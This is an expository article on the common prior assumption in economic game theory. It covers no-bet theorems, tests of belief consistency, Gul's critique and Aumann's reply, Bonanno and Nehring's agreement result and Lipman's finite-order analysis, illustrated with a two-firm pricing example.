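- high-cost Ada: (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3)
- low-cost Ben: (3/4, 0, 1/4, 0)
- high-cost Ben: (0, 1/4, 0, 3/4)

Ada's possible priors are the weighted averages of her two types' beliefs, so they form the line segment between her two points. Ben's possible priors form the segment between his. With more types, the segments become larger convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their points. A common prior is a point in every player's set.

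Since the four probabilities must add up to 1, both segments lie in a three-dimensional space. Two segments in three dimensions usually don't intersect, which also shows why consistency is exceptional in this market. When they don't intersect, we can place a plane between them. Here one such plane contains all the distributions that give matching costs a probability of 5/7. Ada's segment, where that probability is 2/3, lies on one side, and Ben's, where it is 3/4, lies on the other.

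The plane determines a bet. If Ben wins $1 on a match and pays $2.50 on a mismatch, his expected payoff is zero on the plane, where the probability of a match is 5/7. His expected payoff is positive on his side of the plane and negative on Ada's. This holds at the ends of the segments too, so all four types expect to gain. Samet's proof for two players is the general form of this argument, since a plane can always separate two closed, bounded convex sets that have no point in common.

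With more than two players, a bet may have to include several of them at once. In Bonanno's example of three individuals and three states, no two individuals' beliefs conflict, but no common prior fits all three. No pair of them could therefore agree on a bet in which both always expected to gain. All three would accept this one:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual 1** | +$1 | −$6 | +$7 |
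| **Individual 2** | −$4 | +$5 | +$1 |
| **Individual 3** | +$3 | +$1 | −$8 |

The first individual cannot tell *b* from *c* and thinks them equally likely, so she expects 50 cents when either occurs and receives $1 in *a*. The second cannot tell *a* from *b* and thinks them equally likely, so he also expects 50 cents when either occurs. The third thinks *a* three times as likely as *c* and expects 3/4 × $3 − 1/4 × $8, or 25 cents. Samet proves, for any number of players, that a bet like this exists whenever the players' sets of priors have no point in common.

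The result defines consistency in terms of what the players believe now, without reference to an earlier stage. Morris welcomes this but points out that if the common prior assumption means only that there are no mutually attractive bets, then using it to explain why people do not bet is circular.

### Bets to which some players are indifferent

The bets in this theorem give every player a positive expected payoff in every state. Hellman and Pintér call them *agreeable* and contrast them with *acceptable* bets, in which no player ever expects to lose and at least one player expects to gain in at least one state. Every agreeable bet is acceptable, so ruling out acceptable bets is a stricter condition. A finite type space meets it exactly when it has a common prior with full support.

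The firms that burn either gas or coal illustrate the difference. Only the gas-burning types have consistent beliefs. No agreeable bet exists, because the gas-burning types cannot all expect to gain from one. But the owners can bet on matching costs at 2.5 to 1 if the fuel is coal and cancel the bet if it is gas. This bet is acceptable because the gas-burning types expect to break even and the coal-burning types expect a profit. This agrees with the earlier finding that a common prior exists only if it gives coal a probability of zero.

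A type's certainty can have the same effect. Suppose again that a low-cost Ada is sure that Ben is low-cost, and a low-cost Ben is sure that Ada is. They make a bet in which Ben pays Ada $1 if only he is low-cost, and Ada pays Ben $1 if only she is. The low-cost types do not mind the bet, because each is sure of never having to pay. A high-cost type who thinks the other owner might be low-cost expects to gain. The only common prior gives these high-cost types a probability of zero.

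The result for agreeable bets can fail when there are infinitely many states. Hellman and Pintér explain that, for standard countably additive probabilities, it needs extra assumptions, such as a countable set of states. They show that the result for acceptable bets extends to all infinite type spaces if the common prior is replaced by *strong consistency*, a condition on how the players' sets of priors relate to one another. In any type space, the players' beliefs are strongly consistent if and only if no acceptable bet exists.

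They also show that this kind of consistency can hold even when no distribution represents it. Two of their examples use uncountably many copies of an endless chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Anne recognises state 0 but cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Her opponent cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on, and thinks the two states in each of these pairs are equally likely.

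In one example, Anne also thinks that the two states in each of her pairs are equally likely. Suppose she wins $1 in even-numbered states and loses $1 in odd-numbered ones on one copy of the chain. Each player has an expected gain of zero whenever they are unsure of the state, but in state 0 Anne knows she will win. The bet is acceptable, so the beliefs are not strongly consistent.

In the other example, Anne thinks state 1 is twice as likely as state 2, and she has similar beliefs about certain later pairs, spaced increasingly far apart. Suppose she again wins $1 in state 0. Her opponent will accept only if she loses at least $1 in state 1. She then needs to win at least $2 in state 2, because she thinks it is only half as likely. The stakes double again at each such later pair, so they grow without limit. Hellman and Pintér allow only bets with bounded stakes, so there is no acceptable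 bet and the beliefs are strongly consistent.

Yet both examples have the same distribution as their only common prior. It gives probability zero to every countable set of states, including every complete chain, so it cannot reflect what happens within a chain. Hellman and Pintér therefore prefer to speak of "consistency of beliefs" rather than a common prior.

### Expectations about expectations

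Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, gave a different test, which involves no betting. We ask Ada for the probability that the costs match, then ask Ben what he expects Ada's answer to be, then ask Ada what she expects Ben's answer to be, and so on. A second sequence starts with Ben. Samet proved that every such sequence converges to a limit that is common knowledge. In a connected type space with positive beliefs, a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity we might ask about, the limit is the same whoever answers first. That limit is the quantity's expected value under the common prior.

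We can try this on the first joint table, with entries 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, where the prior probability of a match is 0.7. Each answer depends on the type of the owner who gives it, so the table shows the low-cost type's answer first and the high-cost type's second:

| Step | Starting with Ada | Starting with Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.667 or 0.750 | 0.800 or 0.600 |
| **2** | 0.683 or 0.717 | 0.733 or 0.650 |
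| **3** | 0.694 or 0.708 | 0.717 or 0.683 |
| **Limit** | 0.700 | 0.700 |

In the inconsistent market, the sequences are constant. Ada's answer is 2/3 whatever her type, so Ben expects her to answer 2/3, Ada expects Ben to expect 2/3, and so on. The sequence that starts with Ben stays at 3/4. Since the limits differ, there is no common prior. Samet derives Aumann's theorem from his own theorem in this way.

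Checking a single quantity can miss a conflict. Even in the inconsistent market, the two limits are equal for the probability that Ben is low-cost. Ben knows his own costs, so putting him first adds a step to Ada's sequence without changing its limit. Samet shows that checking the probability of each state is sufficient.

The meaning of the limit is less clear. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, quotes Nehring's complaint that the test is "epistemically somewhat opaque", because at the limit we can no longer say whose expectation it is. Hellman shows that with two players, the limits are informative even when they differ, because they determine a prior for each player. In the inconsistent market, these are the two separate priors that give each owner's own types equal weight.

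### Almost common priors

The tests so far give a yes-or-no answer, but inconsistent beliefs may still be close to having a common prior. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines the prior distance of two players' beliefs using the closest pair of priors, one from each player's set. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. In the inconsistent market, the two equal-weight priors are one closest pair. Each of their four entries differs by 1/24 (1/3 against 3/8, or 1/6 against 1/8), so the prior distance is 1/12.

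Hellman proves that if two players' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they cannot differ by more than the prior distance. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the distance is zero. Ada's and Ben's probabilities differ by the full prior distance, since 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12. Hellman uses this bound to answer the objection that almost anything can happen once we drop the common prior assumption.

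The distance also limits how much the players can expect to win from each other. If the prior distance is 1/12 and a player's best and worst results differ by at most $2, no bet can give both owners an expected gain of more than $1/12, or about 8.3 cents, in every state. Both owners expect to gain this maximum if Ben wins about 58 cents on a match and pays about $1.42 on a mismatch. A bookmaker who charged each of them 9 cents would end all such bets, so small inconsistencies may have no visible effect when betting is costly.

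### An outsider who cannot lose

A third person could profit from the disagreement without risk. Suppose she pays Ada 67 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the costs match, and sells an identical ticket to Ben for 74 cents. She makes 7 cents whatever happens, so the two owners together are open to a Dutch book, even though neither is alone.

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, build a theory of games on the requirement that players avoid such losses as a group. They start from choices because an observer can see choices but not beliefs. If Ada charges $8.90 when she could have charged $5.40, she evidently prefers the profits from $8.90, given her beliefs about Ben's price. She should then accept a small side bet that pays her the profit from $8.90 minus the profit from $5.40, whatever price Ben sets. The observer can make such bets with every player and combine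 them.

An outcome of the game is *jointly coherent* if no combination of these bets makes the players, as a group, lose money in that outcome and win money in no other. Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some *correlated equilibrium*. A correlated equilibrium is a single probability distribution over combinations of the players' strategies. If a mediator used it to choose a combination and privately advised each player to play their part, nobody would expect to gain by ignoring the advice. The players therefore act as if they had a common prior about how the game will be played. Nau and McCardle thus derive the common prior that Aumann had assumed as an axiom.

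Nau (1992), in *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, extends the argument to Harsanyi's games. He supposes that players learn one another's probabilities and utilities by offering and accepting gambles. He argues that if the players also avoid sure losses as a group, the common prior assumption is compatible with a subjective view of probability.

The argument depends on treating the players as a group. Ada is happy to sell her ticket for 67 cents and Ben to buy his for 74, so neither has a reason to refuse the outsider unless they care about their combined losses or notice that they could bet with each other instead.

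A further objection is that betting prices do not measure belief alone. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, discuss an argument by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler that almost any method of eliciting probabilities through transactions gives distorted answers when a person's wealth depends on the event. The distorted figures are *risk-neutral probabilities*, which are proportional to

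(probability of the state) × (value of an extra dollar in that state)

Suppose that matching costs lead to a price war, which leaves Ada poorer and makes an extra dollar worth 1.5 times as much to her. She believes the probability of a match is 2/3, which means odds of 2, but she will bet at odds of 2 × 1.5 = 3, as though the probability were 3/4. Ben believes the probability is 3/4, and he bets at that probability if his wealth does not depend on the match. There is then no small bet that both of them want, so the betting test does not detect that their beliefs are inconsistent. Conversely, if both believed the probability was 2/3, the same price war would lead Ada to buy insurance from Ben, and an observer might mistake this for a difference of opinion.

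Nau and McCardle accept that prices mix beliefs with attitudes to risk but do not consider this a problem. They argue that we can call numerical probabilities known, let alone common knowledge, only when people have traded until no profitable trades remain. At that point everyone's risk-neutral probabilities agree. Milgrom and Stokey's assumptions have a similar effect, since their traders trade on their different views of the weather before any private information arrives.

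In *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games*, Nau applies the common prior assumption to the players' risk-neutral probabilities rather than their true ones. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, adds that people in a financial market must agree publicly on risk-neutral probabilities, although their true probabilities may differ. The absence of sure gains therefore supports a common prior for betting prices, which is a weaker condition than Harsanyi's requirement that all the players' beliefs come from one distribution.

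## What a prior means when there was no earlier stage

If Ada's and Ben's beliefs pass the consistency tests, we can write down a common prior for them, even if they have always known their own costs and so never held that prior. Economists disagree about what the common prior assumption means in this case, and some doubt that it means anything.

### A type space for every hierarchy

Harsanyi replaced the endless chain of expectations with types. In 1985 Mertens and Zamir went back to the chain and built a type space from it. Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, explain the construction for two players and mention earlier versions by other mathematicians. The construction starts from S, the set of facts in doubt. In the market, S consists of the four possible pairs of costs.

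Ada's first-order belief is a distribution over S. Each higher-order belief is a distribution over combinations of a fact in S and the lower-order beliefs that Ben might hold. The whole sequence is her *belief hierarchy*. Many such sequences contradict themselves. Suppose Ada's second-order belief gives probability 0.5 to the possibility that Ben is low-cost and optimistic about her costs, and 0.3 to the possibility that he is low-cost and pessimistic about them. Her first-order belief must then give probability 0.8 to his being low-cost. A hierarchy is *coherent* if all its orders fit together in this way and the player knows her own beliefs. Mertens and Zamir kept only the coherent hierarchies in which the player is certain that the others' hierarchies are coherent, certain that the others are certain of this too, and so on.

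A hierarchy lists Ada's beliefs one order at a time, so it may seem to leave out what she believes about Ben's hierarchy as a whole. But a theorem of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov implies that her beliefs of all finite orders, if they are coherent, determine exactly one distribution over the facts and Ben's complete hierarchies. If T is the set of hierarchies that remain and Δ means "the set of all probability distributions over", the elements of the two sides of

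T ≅ Δ(S × T)

match one to one. Each hierarchy is therefore a type in Harsanyi's sense, since it determines a belief about the facts and about the other player's type. Economists call T the *universal type space*.

A state of the world in this space consists of the facts and a hierarchy for each player. We can recover a smaller model from any state by collecting the states that some player thinks possible, then the states that some player would think possible in those, and so on. If we start from any of the market's four states, we get all four back.

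Mertens and Zamir then defined *consistent states*. A distribution P over states is consistent if, for every player *i* and every event E,

P(E) = Σ P(ω) × pᵢ(E | ω)

where the sum runs over the states ω, and pᵢ(E | ω) is the probability that player *i* gives E in state ω. With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum. In words, P must equal the average of each player's posteriors, weighted by P itself. A state is consistent if it belongs to the support of such a distribution.

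All four states of the market are consistent when Ada's and Ben's odds ratios are both 4, but none is when the ratios are 4 and 9. The universal space contains both markets because its construction does not use a prior. So Harsanyi's types do not imply a common prior, even when we build them from complete hierarchies. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, points out that the players' hierarchies in the actual state determine whether a common prior exists, although people usually describe the assumption as one about beliefs before anyone received information.

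### Gul's objection

Aumann argued in 1987, using a common prior, that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of a Bayesian view of the world. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, replied that we can read Aumann's model in two ways and that neither reading supports this conclusion.

On the *hierarchy* reading, a state records what the players believe now. Gul's argument against a common prior then runs as follows:

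1. The players' present hierarchies are the only beliefs that the model describes.
2. The states other than the true one are there to write those hierarchies down. They do not represent outcomes of some earlier event that might have turned out differently.
3. A prior is a distribution over all these states, from before the players had their present information. There was no such time, so no player ever held this distribution as a belief.
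4. To say that the players have the same prior is therefore to say nothing about what any of them believes.

Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, quotes Gul's description of priors on this reading as "artifacts of a notational device". Gul objected that even if we can calculate whether a common prior exists, we do not know what we would be accepting about the players by assuming one.

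He illustrated the problem with an example in which Ada has looked out of the window and knows whether it is raining, and Ben has not looked. Ben's probability of rain is either 0.4 or 0.5, and Ada thinks these equally likely whatever the weather. All this is common knowledge. No common prior fits these beliefs, because it would have to give a single odds ratio between the weather and Ben's opinion. Ada's beliefs imply a ratio of 1, since she sees no association between the two, while Ben's imply a ratio of 2/3, since his odds on rain are 2/3 in one case and 1 in the other. Yet there is no event about which they openly disagree, in the sense of Aumann's agreement theorem. If there was never a time when Ada did not know the weather, it is hard to say what is wrong with their beliefs.

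On the *prior* reading, the earlier stage really happened and the players held beliefs then, so it makes sense to ask whether those beliefs were the same. But Bayesian rationality requires only that each player have a prior and update it correctly. It is an additional assumption that the priors are equal or commonly known.

Aumann's model raises a further difficulty on this reading, because its states include the players' own actions. At the earlier stage, Ada would need a probability for each price she herself might charge. In Savage's theory, however, people assign probabilities to what lies outside their control and then choose their actions. In the abstract to a 2023 reprint of *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul calls the prior reading "distinctively non-Bayesian".

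The objection is strongest against Aumann's claim that equilibrium follows from Bayesian rationality alone. It does not apply when an economist assumes a common prior because a real lottery took place. Even when there was no lottery, the objection does not show that the assumption is false.

### A state that both owners know is false

Dekel and Gul give a small example of how artificial the states can be. Suppose a new sales tax is coming. Ada and Ben each know this, but neither knows whether the other has heard. A model of their beliefs needs four states:

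| State | Is the tax coming? | Does Ada know? | Does Ben know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **b** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **c** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **d** | No | No | No |

The true state is *a*. Ada cannot rule out *b*, in which Ben would be unsure about the tax and would think *d* possible. So the model must include *d*, even though both owners know *d* is not the true state.

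A prior has to give *d* a probability. Dekel and Gul point out that the Mertens–Zamir construction supplies players' beliefs given their information, but no prior. They also doubt that Savage's method could supply one, because we would have to ask Ada how she would bet if she did not know about the tax. Her answer would describe preferences she does not have, whereas Savage wanted to measure belief by choices that people could make.

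They use the same example against the idea that people with identical information would have identical beliefs. In the true state, Ben's information is that the state is *a* or *c*, so he knows that the tax is coming but not whether Ada knows. For Ada to have exactly this information, she would have to know that the tax is coming without knowing whether she knows it.

Dekel and Gul accept priors where an earlier stage exists. Oil companies that take separate samples from the same tract can have had the same information beforehand. If bidders in an auction come from a population whose tastes everyone knows, that population can also provide a prior. But they can find no plausible story of this kind for auctions in which each bidder knows her own valuation and her beliefs about the others' valuations depend on it.

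Dekel and Gul also question *ex ante efficiency*, a standard economists use to compare arrangements such as auctions or insurance contracts. An arrangement is ex ante efficient if no alternative would raise the payoff one player expects before learning her type without lowering the payoff another expects before learning his. If there was never a time before the players knew their types, it is unclear whose interests the standard measures. Dekel and Gul are more comfortable with assumptions about the true state, such as that the players' rationality is common knowledge there, which use the other states only to describe what players believe about one another.

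### Aumann's reply

Aumann answered in the same issue of *Econometrica*, in *Common Priors: A Reply to Gul*. He did not claim that the earlier stage had to be real. According to Hédoin, he described a model in which players receive information over time and imposed two requirements:

- Players with the same information have the same probabilities.
- Players who receive new information update their probabilities by Bayes's rule.

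He proved that players who meet both requirements have a common prior, which is what they would believe if they had only the information they share. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes his summary of the assumption, that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only", and finds the same idea in several of his papers.

Aumann considered it normal to argue from a situation that never occurred. He wrote that any axiomatic theory does this, since its axioms cover hypothetical cases as well as real ones. Savage's axioms, for example, concern a person's preferences among gambles that nobody will ever offer her. On this view, the common prior assumption means that Ada and Ben, as they are now, would agree if neither had any private information, even if they were never in that position.

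He also addressed cases in which a real earlier stage took place and the players' priors differed. Suppose Ada and Ben met before either knew anything about their costs and found that they already disagreed. By the first requirement, they must have arrived with different information, so the common prior belongs to a still earlier stage, which may be hypothetical. Aumann said he knew of no evidence or argument that players could have different priors and common knowledge of that difference.

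Hédoin objects that the first requirement is just the common prior assumption stated informally, so the theorem will convince only people who already accept that assumption. He suggests a more charitable reading, in which Aumann is defending the methodological rule that economists should look for differences in information when they explain differences in behaviour.

The reply answers the charge that the assumption is meaningless, because "they would agree if they had the same information" makes sense for many pairs of people, such as two doctors who have seen different test results. The claim works less well in the sales tax example, where Ada could share Ben's information only by no longer knowing what is in her own mind. The reply also gives no reason to believe the first requirement, which a follower of de Finetti would reject. If any disagreement at a real earlier stage is evidence of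 a still earlier difference in information, it is hard to see what disagreement could count against the assumption.

### Agreement on everything commonly known

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, take Gul's criticism seriously but think we can state the assumption in terms of present beliefs alone. They begin with complete information, where everyone's beliefs are common knowledge and consistency means that everyone has the same beliefs. Under incomplete information, people's beliefs have to differ in some ways, so Bonanno and Nehring require only the commonly known aspects of those beliefs to be equal.

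An "aspect" can be the probability of an event, the expected value of a quantity, or the set of actions that would maximise a given payoff. In general, it is any rule that assigns a value to each probability distribution such that if two distributions have the same value, every weighted average of them has that value too.

Without this condition, the definition would count some differences in information as disagreements. Suppose Ben knows whether his costs are low and Ada thinks the chance is 1/2. We could measure how sure each of them is by |1 − 2*p*|, where *p* is the probability they assign to Ben's costs being low. It is common knowledge that Ben scores 1 and Ada scores 0, but they do not disagree, since the scores differ only because Ben knows more. The measure fails the condition because *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 both score 1, while their average, *p* = 1/2, scores 0.

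Two people are in *Comprehensive Agreement* if there is no aspect of their beliefs that they commonly believe takes different values for the two of them. Bonanno and Nehring prove that in a finite model this holds exactly when the two people's beliefs have a common prior, in a weak sense that allows for false beliefs. The proof uses the same geometry as the no-bet theorems. The result holds even if we check only aspects with two values, "would accept this gamble" and "would not".

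The theorem shows what is wrong in the example of Ada at the window. Imagine a ticket with these payments:

| | Ben's probability of rain is 0.4 | Ben's probability of rain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | $0 | $22 |
| **No rain** | $20 | $2 |

Ada knows which row she is in and thinks the columns equally likely, so she expects $11 in either row. Ben knows which column he is in. He expects 0.6 × $20 = $12 in the left column and 0.5 × $22 + 0.5 × $2 = $12 in the right. It is therefore common knowledge that Ada values the ticket at $11 and Ben at $12. They openly disagree about the ticket's value, but not about the probability of any single event.

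This is mathematically close to Morris's no-bet theorem, as Bonanno and Nehring say, but they treat agreement as the meaning of consistency, whereas earlier writers had treated it as a surprising consequence. Gul wanted to know what we accept when we accept a common prior. For two people, Bonanno and Nehring can answer that we accept the absence of open disagreement. The theorem does not address whether rational people should be free of open disagreement.

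They also apply the idea to one person at different times, treating her on Monday and on Tuesday as two individuals. If she forgets nothing, agreement between the two amounts to updating by Bayes's rule, which few economists dispute. If she does forget, her Tuesday beliefs may not follow from her Monday beliefs by updating, but we can still ask whether the two sets agree on everything commonly known between them. A common prior can then serve as a standard of consistency for her beliefs even if she never held it.

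### False beliefs and a third player

The weak kind of common prior, which Bonanno and Nehring call Harsanyi Quasi Consistency, can exist even when someone is plainly wrong. In their example, one person knows how to spell Harsanyi's name, while the other is certain that it is "Harsaniy" and that they both commonly believe this. The first person knows about the mistake, but the disagreement is not commonly believed because the second person thinks they agree, so Comprehensive Agreement holds. The common prior assigns probability one to a state in which the name is "Harsaniy" and probability zero to the actual state.

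A stronger version, Strong Harsanyi Consistency, requires the prior to give the actual state a positive probability. Bonanno and Nehring prove that it holds exactly when three conditions are met:

- The weaker kind of common prior exists.
- Nobody is certain of anything false.
- It is common belief that nobody is certain of anything false.

The last two conditions concern the fit between beliefs and facts. Bonanno and Nehring do not think that rationality alone can justify them, since a rational person may be certain of something false. They show that somewhat weaker conditions are enough, but these still require that whatever is commonly believed be true. Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium needs the strong version, so showing that rational people never openly disagree does not establish everything the theorem requires.

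The answer to Gul is also less complete with more than two players. Agreement compares two players at a time, and three players can agree in pairs without having a common prior, as in Bonanno's example with three states. To cover such cases, Bonanno and Nehring use the condition from the no-bet theorems, with common belief in place of common knowledge.

This restores the result for any number of players, but they find it less satisfactory as an account of what consistency means. Each person in a bet values a different set of payments, so the condition no longer means that people's beliefs are equal in some respect. They are not sure that anyone can justify it without bringing back the earlier stage.

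### What finitely many questions can reveal

Suppose an economist interviews Ada and Ben to find out whether they have a common prior. She asks each for a first-order belief, then a second-order belief, and stops after some number of orders. Lipman proves that if the players' beliefs come from a finite model in which their priors have the same support, she can't rule out a common prior this way. For any state in that model and any number N, another finite model with a common prior has a state in which the players' beliefs up to order N are the same.

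His example involves the sale of an asset. Suppose Ada owns a used machine worth either $100 or $200, and Ben is a potential buyer. Neither has private information, but Ada gives the low value a probability of 2/3 and Ben gives it 1/3. Ada therefore values the machine at about $133 and Ben at about $167. All this is common knowledge. Both would like a sale at $150, and they have no common prior.

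To reproduce their first- and second-order beliefs, Lipman makes four copies of each state. The machine is worth $100 in L1 to L4 and $200 in H1 to H4, and the common prior makes all eight states equally likely. The owners now have private information:

| Ada cannot tell apart | Ada's valuation | Ben cannot tell apart | Ben's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, H1 | $133 | L1, H1, H2 | $167 |
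| L3, L4, H2 | $133 | L2, H3, H4 | $167 |
| H3, H4 | $200 | L3, L4 | $100 |

Suppose the true state is L1. Ada values the machine at $133 and Ben values it at $167, as before. Each is certain of the other's valuation. For example, Ada thinks the state may be L1, L2 or H1, and Ben's valuation is $167 in all three.

The models differ at the third order. Ada assigns probability 1/3 to L2. In L2, Ben could not rule out H3 and H4, where she would value the machine at $200. So she is no longer certain that Ben is certain of her valuation. Lipman adds more copies to push the difference to a higher order. Matching N orders takes 2ᴺ copies of each state, or 2,048 states in all for ten orders.

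Under the support condition, for example, Ada cannot be certain that the machine is worth $100 and also certain that Ben is certain it is worth $200. A common prior that gives every information set positive probability cannot produce these beliefs, because it would have to give positive probability to a state in which the machine is worth $100 and Ben has ruled that state out. Ben cannot rule out a state with positive prior probability by updating the same prior. Two questions to Ada would reveal the problem. If the original model has countably many states, Lipman also needs a condition on how fast the players' probabilities shrink along the list of states.

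In the market with odds ratios of 4 and 9, every type considers both types of the other owner possible, so the theorem applies. Ten rounds of questions about the owners' actual beliefs would not rule out a common prior. The odds-ratio test reveals the inconsistency because we assume that the four types and their beliefs are common knowledge, which no finite number of questions can establish.

For the same reason, Lipman's result does not conflict with the no-bet theorems. In the original model of the machine, it is common knowledge that both owners expect to gain from a sale at $150, which is impossible under a common prior. In the eight-state model, each owner expects to gain and knows that the other does, but this is not common knowledge, and the sale does not happen once they reason it through.

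It unravels the same way the coaches' bet did. Ada refuses in H3 and H4, where she knows the machine is worth $200. Ben therefore refuses when his information is "L2, H3 or H4", and he also refuses in L3 and L4. So Ada refuses when her information is "L3, L4 or H2". Only L1 and H1 remain, where the average value is exactly $150 and neither owner expects to gain.

The copying cannot go on forever, because a common prior cannot make infinitely many states equally likely. The complete hierarchies still determine whether a common prior exists. Lipman concludes that the common prior assumption mainly restricts the whole infinite hierarchy, not its finite parts.

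Lipman noted in an earlier draft, *Approximately Common Priors* (1995), that this makes the line between differences in belief and differences in information less clear than it seems. That partly supports Aumann, since differences in information can account for any finite part of these disagreements. It also means Aumann's principle rules out very little that an interviewer could observe.

Lipman also proves that states with a common prior lie arbitrarily close to every state in the universal type space. Nyarko had found that consistent beliefs are vanishingly rare, but he varied beliefs within a fixed set of types, while Lipman can add types. Lipman's measure of closeness also gives little weight to beliefs of very high order, and he warns that players in two states that are close by this measure may behave very differently. In the machine example, both owners are willing to trade in the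 original model, but in the copy neither can expect to gain from trading once both have reasoned it through, however many orders of belief we match.

### A common prior only on the whole space

In a finite model, if a common prior for the whole space gives positive probability to a commonly known set of states, updating the prior on that set yields a common prior for it. With infinitely many states, however, the prior may give probability zero to every minimal set that the players can commonly know.

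For example, suppose someone spins the hand of a dial so that every position is equally likely. Ada learns only how far the hand is from the 12 o'clock mark, not on which side. Ben learns only how far it is from another mark. Each thinks the hand is equally likely to be on either side of their mark, and the uniform distribution over the dial is a common prior.

Suppose the angle between the marks is an irrational fraction of a full turn. If we reflect the hand's position in one mark, then in the other, and keep alternating, we never complete a cycle. The positions we reach form the smallest set that Ada and Ben can commonly know to contain the true one. There are infinitely many of these positions, and Ada and Ben's beliefs require them all to have equal probability, so there is no common prior on this set. We cannot obtain one by updating the uniform distribution, because it gives the set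 probability zero.

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Belief Spaces*, Simon (2000) constructs a more striking case with four people. The states come entirely from what the four know about a single proposition, what they know about one another's knowledge of it, and so on. Each person's probability for any event is always 0, 1/2 or 1, and their beliefs vary continuously from state to state. The whole space has a common prior, but no subset that the four people know in common has one.

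Bonanno and Nehring's theorem assumes finitely many states, so it does not cover this example, where the two ways of understanding a prior give different answers. If we imagine the four people before they received any information, they could all have held the same prior. But no common prior fits their beliefs if we look only at the states that remain relevant given what they now know in common.

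## Arguments for and against requiring a common prior

Harsanyi thought an economist should normally assume that Ada and Ben have a common prior. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, he argued for analysing a game with a consistent model unless there are special reasons not to, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants an inconsistent one. He also extended his theory to inconsistent games for situations that require them.

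### Inconsistencies that disappear on a closer look

Harsanyi also warned that players' beliefs can look inconsistent only because the economist has described their types too narrowly and left out something that one of them knows.

In the market where Ada gives matching costs a probability of 2/3 and Ben gives them 3/4, their beliefs could differ because Ben has read a trade report that Ada has not seen. The probability of a match would be 3/4 if the report described a strong link between the firms' costs, and 7/12 if it described a weak one. Ben has read that the link is strong, so he believes 3/4. Ada thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, so she believes their average, 2/3.

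An economist who lists only costs records 2/3 for Ada and 3/4 for Ben, calculates odds ratios of 4 and 9, and concludes that there is no common prior. If Ben's type also includes what he read, he has four possible types instead of two, and this table fits everyone's beliefs:

| | Ben low-cost, read "strong" | Ben low-cost, read "weak" | Ben high-cost, read "strong" | Ben high-cost, read "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
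| **Ada low-cost** | 9/48 | 7/48 | 3/48 | 5/48 |
| **Ada high-cost** | 3/48 | 5/48 | 9/48 | 7/48 |

The larger model describes a different situation, because Ada does not know whether Ben's probability is 3/4 or 7/12, whereas in the original market both owners' beliefs are common knowledge. If he told her it was 3/4, she would realise that the report describes a strong link and raise her own probability to 3/4. If she hears his figure, knows where he got it and still keeps her own probability at 2/3, adding the report to his type does not remove the inconsistency.

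An economist may not be able to tell these cases apart just by asking the owners about their beliefs, because differences in information can produce beliefs like theirs up to any finite order, as Lipman showed. It therefore makes sense to look for missing information first, although the economist may not find any.

Harsanyi also expected agreement because he did not regard a rational person's prior as simply a matter of opinion. In *Bayesian decision theory, subjective and objective probabilities, and acceptance of empirical hypotheses* (1983), he called for rational criteria for choosing priors and discussed the principle of indifference, the principle of maximum entropy (which favours the most even distribution that fits what one knows) and a preference for simple hypotheses. Hédoin points out that Harsanyi thought Bayesianism compatible with a "necessitarian" view, on which the situation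 determines the only probabilities a rational person can use.

Two people can apply these criteria and get different answers. Suppose neither owner knows anything about the firms' costs. Ada treats the four pairs of types as equally likely, so she gives a match a probability of 1/2. Ben treats the three possible numbers of low-cost firms (zero, one and two) as equally likely, so he gives a match a probability of 2/3. Both have applied the principle of indifference, but to different lists of possibilities. Maximum entropy gives the same two answers if the owners start from these lists.

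Hédoin adds a difficulty that arises when the uncertainty is about people. Even if some set of criteria determines rational priors, Ann can reliably use it to predict what Bob will do only if he uses the same criteria, because his behaviour depends on his own beliefs. She has to assign a personal probability to whether he does.

### Same information, same probabilities

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defended a stronger position, which he referred to as the Harsanyi doctrine. His argument runs roughly as follows:

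1. Rational people base their probabilities on their information.
2. People who have always had exactly the same information therefore have no rational basis for different probabilities.
3. If we set aside everything that Ada and Ben know privately, they have the same information.
4. They would then have the same probabilities, which are their common prior.

Aumann supported the first premise by contrasting probabilities with tastes. We criticise people for wishful thinking, and we can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what our tastes should be.

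The step from the first premise to the second assumes what philosophers call the Uniqueness Thesis, that a given body of evidence supports only one rational belief. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Harvey Lederman states a Bayesian version, according to which there is a single prior μ such that a person with evidence E is fully rational about a proposition P only if she gives P the probability μ(P | E).

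Suppose Ada and Ben read the same survey, in which 3 out of 10 firms like theirs have low costs, and each estimates the chance that the next such firm does too. Ada starts by treating every possible proportion of low-cost firms as equally likely, so by Bayes's rule her estimate is 4/12, or 1/3. Ben starts more confident that the proportion is near one half, as if he had begun with Ada's prior and already seen four firms of each kind, so his estimate is 8/20, or 2/5. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence. De Finetti would find no fault with either of them. The Uniqueness Thesis implies that at least one of them is less than fully rational, but it does not specify which.

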